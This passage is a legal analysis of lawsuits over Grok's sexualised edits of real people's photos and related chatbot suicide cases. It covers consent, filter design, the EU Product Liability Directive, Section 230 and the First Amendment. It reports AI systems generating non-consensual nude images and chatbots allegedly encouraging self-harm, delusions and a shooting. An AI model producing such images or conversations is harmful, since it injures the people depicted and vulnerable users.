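SpaceXSI's argument that the images are obviously fake works best against claims about deception. A viewer who knows an image is artificial won't believe Asato posed for it. On Benn's account of consent, however, the image can still wrong her, because it is recognisably of her and she never agreed to it. English courts have not yet decided whether misuse of private information covers this sort of wrong.

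Asato wants the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to ensure that Grok cannot make manipulated images of her. SpaceXSI says she isn't entitled to such an order. The order would also be difficult to carry out, because a generator can recognise Asato in an upload that doesn't name her only if the company stores data about her face. No safeguard tested so far could guarantee that Grok never makes such images. The company could probably make them rare, and a court might prefer to order that.

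### The case for the defence

xAI can argue that stricter safeguards cost money, block harmless pictures and suppress lawful expression.

Running costs seem to be the weakest point of a classifier as an alternative design, because it needs computing power for every image. But OpenAI checks billions of images a week, so the expense is evidently manageable for a large company. A small developer could argue more convincingly that the expense is too high, especially if the only effective classifier required as much computing as the generator itself.

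The strength of the over-refusal argument depends on how people are using the service. Suppose a crude filter blocks 90 percent of sexualised images and 10 percent of all others. During the surge, about 65 percent of Grok's images on X were sexualised, according to the CCDH. If only one in five of those was non-consensual, the filter would block about 12 non-consensual images and 50 permissible ones out of every 100 generated, or roughly four permissible images for each abusive one. In normal use, if 1 image in 10,000 is abusive, the same filter would block more than 1,100 harmless images for each abusive one.

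xAI can fairly point out that it had to choose its safeguards before the surge, when a crude filter would have looked like a poor bargain. That is a reason to build a more accurate filter, or at least to prepare a strict one for emergencies. Doe's image appeared more than a week after xAI added the edit button, so the company had some time to notice what users were doing.

Lawful expression is a more serious concern. Adults may want sexual pictures of invented people, and most of these are legal. According to Popular AI, Elon Musk wrote on January 14 that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in R-rated films. A filter that blocked all nudity would prevent this use. Satirists may also have good reasons to put a politician in a silly or mildly sexual scene, and in the United States the First Amendment protects much of what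 they do.

Musk's distinction between imaginary and real people also suggests a narrower alternative design. xAI could allow adult images of invented people but block sexualised edits of uploaded photos of real ones. Users would lose some satire and some legitimate pictures, including bikini pictures of themselves. For photos of private people, though, the safeguard would prevent a serious wrong, and users would lose fairly little. Public figures are a harder case, and a company could reasonably allow an image of a politician in swimming trunks but block a realistic nude.

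### Rulings so far

No US court appears to have ruled on the merits of a claim over Grok's images as of early December 2026. xAI faces more than a dozen suits by individuals, and the public rulings so far mainly concern where and when courts will hear the cases.

In *Doe v. X.AI Corp.*, xAI asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and move it to Texas, where X's terms of service require users to sue. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not shown that their clients agreed to those terms. The judge declined to pause or transfer the suit, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In July, however, a federal judge in New York refused to delay the transfer of a woman's suit to Texas, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports. Neither ruling settles whether Grok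 was defective.

Lawyers may look to social media cases for precedent. On June 9, a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed her, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. The decision gives some support to holding companies liable for software design. It is an imperfect precedent for the Grok case because the plaintiff used the apps herself, while Doe was injured by what someone else did with an app.

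### The EU's new rules on defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. The 1985 rules left this uncertain. The new directive therefore covers hosted image generators, and a substantial update can count as a new product even if the original service is older.

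A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse. A claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design, although evidence that competitors blocked the same requests would presumably help. A manufacturer that keeps control of a product after selling it, as the provider of a hosted service does, can also be liable for defects that arise later, including those caused by a missing safety update.

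The directive also makes technical evidence easier to obtain and use. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its filter settings or test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut that presumption. The same presumption applies when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Claimants may argue that the EU's ban on nudification tools is such a requirement.

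A user's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what a company owes the victim, even if it contributed to the damage. The company can try to recover money from the user afterward, as xAI is attempting to do in Texas. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a company that licenses its model to an app may have to compensate people the app's customers harm.

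The main obstacle for victims of intimate deepfakes is the kind of damage the directive covers. That damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a woman who develops depression after finding a nude image of herself may have a claim. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. A woman who is angry and humiliated but not ill would have to rely on other laws, as would a woman who believes that making the image wronged her regardless of its effect on her health.

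The directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes an altered image model for free would probably escape liability under the directive, but a company that builds that model into a paid app would not, even if it never changed the weights.

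## Product or publisher: which layers the law protects

A company that runs a generator can ask a US judge to dismiss a lawsuit before a jury compares one filter with another. It can argue that the generator isn't a product, so product liability law doesn't apply. It can also argue that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects it, however poor its safeguards were. At this stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The company can still win at trial if the judge refuses to dismiss the case, but a dismissal may mean it never has to disclose how its filters work.

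### Is a generator a product?

Product liability law covers tangible products, not services, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that California should extend it to features of social media platforms. Courts have also been reluctant to apply product liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to treat the book's contents as a defective product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass.

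A generator resembles both the tool and the book. The woman in the holiday photo would call it a tool that lacked a safety device. The company would compare her complaint to the complaint about the book, because she objects to a picture.

Courts disagree about whether even social media platforms are products. A California state judge held that they aren't but let negligence claims against them continue, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. A ruling that Grok isn't a product therefore wouldn't necessarily end a plaintiff's case, but she would have to prove that xAI was careless.

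California also limits strict liability to physical harm to people or property. In *Bogard v. TikTok Inc.*, a 2025 case about tools for reporting videos, the judge in the Northern District of California assumed without deciding that severe enough emotional distress could qualify.

### The Garcia order

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the developer of Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, allegedly after falling in love with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway concluded that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the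 app". The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and reporting mechanisms.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls this distinction illusory in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This seems too strong for age checks, since a court can understand why one is missing without reading any conversations. His objection is stronger when the missing safeguard is a nudity classifier, which judges what a picture shows. The safeguards that do most to prevent harm at generation may therefore be the ones whose absence is hardest to describe as a defect in the app alone.

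Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a defective component, because it had allegedly helped build the underlying model and integrate it into the app. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company that licenses a model to others strictly liable for what their apps do with it. Such a rule would presumably help the Tennessee teenagers who are suing xAI over a licensed model.

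The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, interpreted the order broadly, saying in *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* that the court recognised that AI systems can be products. The order covered one app and only some kinds of claim, and the case later settled, so no jury or appeals court tested the order.

### The Section 230 defence, step by step

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, which Judge Forrest (2025) sets out in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc.*, the company has to show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from another "information content provider". A hosted generator probably meets the first condition, so the dispute will mostly be about the other two.

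To decide whether a claim treats the company as a publisher, a court looks at the duty the company allegedly breached. It asks where the duty comes from and what the company would have to do to fulfil it. If the company could comply only by monitoring or removing other people's content, Section 230 blocks the claim.

A court decides where information came from by asking who created it. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, quotes the statute's definition of a content provider, which includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. So two parties can both be content providers for the same picture. A company has no protection for content it created itself.

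### Claims about reporting and removal

*Doe 1* shows how much can depend on the wording of a complaint. A trafficker posing as a classmate got two boys to send nude images and blackmailed them into making more. A video of the images later appeared on Twitter, now X, in posts that drew more than 150,000 views. Twitter told one of the boys it had found no violation. It removed the posts nine days after his first report, and only after the Department of Homeland Security intervened.

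The boys complained that Twitter made child sexual abuse material too hard to report. For example, its form did not cover private messages and required an account. The court let this claim proceed because Twitter could improve the form without touching anyone's posts. It compared the claim to an earlier one about a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. But the court dismissed the complaint that Twitter had left reported posts online during its review, because deciding what to remove is a publisher's job. In May, the Supreme Court declined to hear the boys' appeal (docket for *Doe v. X Corp.*, 2026).

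The *Bogard* plaintiffs tried to use the opening for reporting tools against TikTok and YouTube. They alleged that the companies' automated tools had found violations in fewer than 5 percent of the videos the plaintiffs reported, which included choking challenges and sexualised children. On December 15, 2025, the judge dismissed their case. Their product liability claim concerned the decisions the tools reached, whereas the boys' claim concerned how hard it was to submit a report. The companies could satisfy the *Bogard* plaintiffs only by moderating more accurately. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Courthouse News that they were considering an appeal.

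| Complaint | What the company would have to change | Does Section 230 block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting form is too hard to use (*Doe 1*) | The form | No |
| Company knew of abuse material but didn't promptly tell NCMEC (*Doe 1*) | Its reports to NCMEC | No |
| Reported posts stay online during review (*Doe 1*) | Which posts it shows | Yes |
| Search and hashtags help users find abuse material (*Doe 1*) | Which searches and hashtags it allows | Yes |
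| Automated tool wrongly clears reported videos (*Bogard*) | Its moderation decisions | Yes |
| Company falsely says that it reviews and removes reported content (*Bogard*) | Its statements | No, but the claim failed for other reasons |

The last row also helps explain why cities and states are suing xAI over what it said about its safeguards, since a company can stop making a false statement without moderating anything.

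These cases leave a deepfake victim with little to sue over when a platform is slow to remove another user's post. The Take It Down Act requires removal, but Baldocchi notes that it offers victims no damages. Section 230 exempts intellectual property claims, but this hasn't helped victims either. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that in a case against X and xAI over images that users had posted, a court rejected the argument that an intimate image is intellectual property.

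### Does the claim treat the generator as a publisher?

Suppose the woman in the holiday photo sues the company whose generator made the nude image. She argues that the company had a duty to design a reasonably safe generator and could have met that duty by not generating the image. The man never posted the image, so the company has no post to remove.

The company's best reply is that running a prompt filter means examining the man's photo and request. Both came from him, so a court could call that monitoring third-party content. But under the *Bogard* order, which quotes an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, moderation "must be the only option" before Section 230 blocks a claim. The company could instead have trained the model differently, checked the finished picture or left out the editing feature. A plaintiff who proposes several of these is therefore safer than one who relies on a prompt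 filter alone.

A plaintiff can also argue that a private request isn't a publication. A generator that declines a request refuses to make something, but it doesn't prevent a user from speaking to others, as a platform does when it blocks a post. This argument seems right, but courts sometimes interpret publishing broadly. The *Bogard* order cites a ruling that treated even a duty to verify users' age and identity as part of publishing, because verification determines who can speak on a platform.

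### Who made the picture?

The man provided the photo of the woman's face and the idea of undressing her. The generator produced the naked body, the lighting, the skin texture and everything else needed to make the picture look real.

The closest ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had written text and generated images for fraudulent investment ads on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have come up with the language without the scammers' inspiration, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta". On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a similar case whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses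 both rulings.

A generator company would cite *Suddeth*, where the judge found that the scammers alone chose to use the plaintiffs' likenesses. The man likewise chose to use his colleague's likeness. She could answer that the tools in *Suddeth* only distributed finished ads, whereas the generator added the naked body that makes her picture abusive. The photo showed her clothed, and the man's request was only a few words, so neither supplied that body.

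Her argument seems better, at least for a picture like this one. It would be much weaker if the man had uploaded a real nude photo and asked the generator to brighten it, because he would then have supplied the abusive content.

It also shouldn't matter that the generator started with someone else's material. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a case against LiveRamp, a data company that sold files on people. The court treated the files as LiveRamp's own content because the company was at least partly responsible for creating them.

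When Grok publicly replies with a picture it generated, xAI is publishing something it arguably created. Section 230 is therefore less of an obstacle to Jane Doe's complaints about automatic posting and the missing delete function than it was to the boys' complaint about removal, even though her complaints concern distribution.

### What remains untested

*Bouck* is weak authority. Katten, a law firm, points out in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that the judge had made no factual findings, that the ruling doesn't bind other courts and that appeals courts may disagree with it. The case also concerned ads, and the tool contributed some of the alleged lies. In January, Swift (2026) wrote in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that US courts had yet to settle whether a generative model is a creator or a host. Miller (2026) suggests in *US lawsuit over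 Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the Tennessee teenagers' case could help settle it.

Early rulings seem to favor plaintiffs. Jonathan Blavin, a lawyer who defended Character Technologies, co-wrote an article saying that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the dismissal stage when AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). State courts may go further. In April, Massachusetts' highest court severely limited Section 230 in a case against Meta, according to *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog.

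It may be years before an appeals court rules on generated images. In August, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) that Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't protect a company from being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument early therefore usually has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. In the meantime, the plaintiff can demand documents about the company's filters, which may encourage the company to settle.

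Getting past Section 230 can also create a new problem. In June, the judge dismissed *Bouck* after all, reasoning that if Meta had helped create the false ads, the case was about misleading investors, and a federal securities law bars such state-law claims. That law wouldn't apply to a woman suing over a deepfake, but she could face a similar problem. The more firmly she argues that the company created the picture, the more easily the company can call it its own speech.

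### The First Amendment

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims, citing earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to an Associated Press report carried by MTSU.

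Several commentators thought her doubts about the output were mistaken. The free speech organisation FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that she had presumed the output to be non-expressive and overlooked the rights of others involved. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called her answer unfortunate. Goldman thinks that words strung together are obviously speech and that the harder question is who the speaker is.

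The critics are probably right that a story or picture is still expression when software makes it. But this wouldn't protect companies completely, since people can be liable for defamation and the Constitution doesn't protect sexual images of real children. The right to receive speech also applies poorly to the holiday photo. In *Garcia*, the words allegedly harmed the person who received them, whereas here the man wants the picture and it wrongs a woman who never asked for it.

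A company that moderates users' posts can use both Section 230 and the First Amendment, as TikTok and YouTube did in *Bogard*, because the posts are other people's but choosing among them is the company's own expressive activity. The two defences are harder to combine for a generated picture. Section 230 doesn't apply if the picture is the company's own speech, and the company can't easily claim the picture as its speech if it is the user's information. Lawyers may still argue both defences in the alternative.

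### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that the company could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that blocking those conversations was technically impossible, though a dangerous conversation may be harder to recognise than a song lyric.

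OpenAI responded that Raine had misused ChatGPT and that Section 230 blocks the claims (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. Authorship may be easier for the plaintiff to establish in a chatbot case than in a deepfake case, because the user supplied only questions and the model produced the sentences that allegedly harmed him.

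A later case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. In a procedural ruling in April 2026, a federal judge declined to pause the federal case while a related one continued in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The state case joined a dozen others against OpenAI, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes families taking their claims to a San Francisco courtroom.

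In another case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a man plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She replied in October that the First Amendment can't shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). That month, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases, and many of their claims resemble those that states had just settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

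### Design or editorial choice?

Companies can reasonably argue that training is editorial, though the argument fits some training decisions better than others. By choosing examples and rewarding some answers over others, a developer decides what its model will express, much as an editor decides what a magazine will print. A developer that trains a chatbot to discuss religion respectfully is shaping a message. If its image model can turn a stranger's photo into a nude because nobody filtered the training data, it is hard to identify a message. Training also happens before the user supplies anything, so a duty to train differently doesn't require the company to monitor what users submit.

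A filter looks more like moderation, because it screens content and blocks some of it. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform engages in expressive activity when it selects and organises other people's speech. A generator company can argue that it does the same when it chooses which pictures to provide. A plaintiff can answer that an output classifier checks images that the company's own model has just made, which is closer to inspecting goods before they leave a factory.

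A company faulted for lacking a check can argue that leaving adults free to make what they like is an editorial policy, and that a court order to add a filter would be censorship. This argument is serious when it concerns sexual pictures of invented adults. It would be much less convincing from xAI about pictures of real people, because xAI's own terms prohibit undressing them, and a company can hardly claim that it meant to express something by producing pictures it forbids.

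Pointing to a company's own rules isn't always enough. The plaintiffs in *Bogard* also argued that the reporting tools had failed to carry out the companies' own policies, and they lost. But they were asking the companies to judge other people's videos. A woman who says that a generator should have checked the picture it made has a stronger argument that her claim is about design, particularly if the check she proposes depends on whether the picture sexualises a real person without her consent rather than on any opinion it expresses.

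Her lawyers should be more careful with the system prompt. The alleged instruction that Grok had no restrictions on adult sexual content may look damaging to a jury, but it is also the part of the system that most resembles an editorial policy. If the case rests mainly on that instruction, xAI can argue that she is suing over its permissive attitude to sex. That argument would be much harder to make if the case rested on a missing check on edits of real people's photos.
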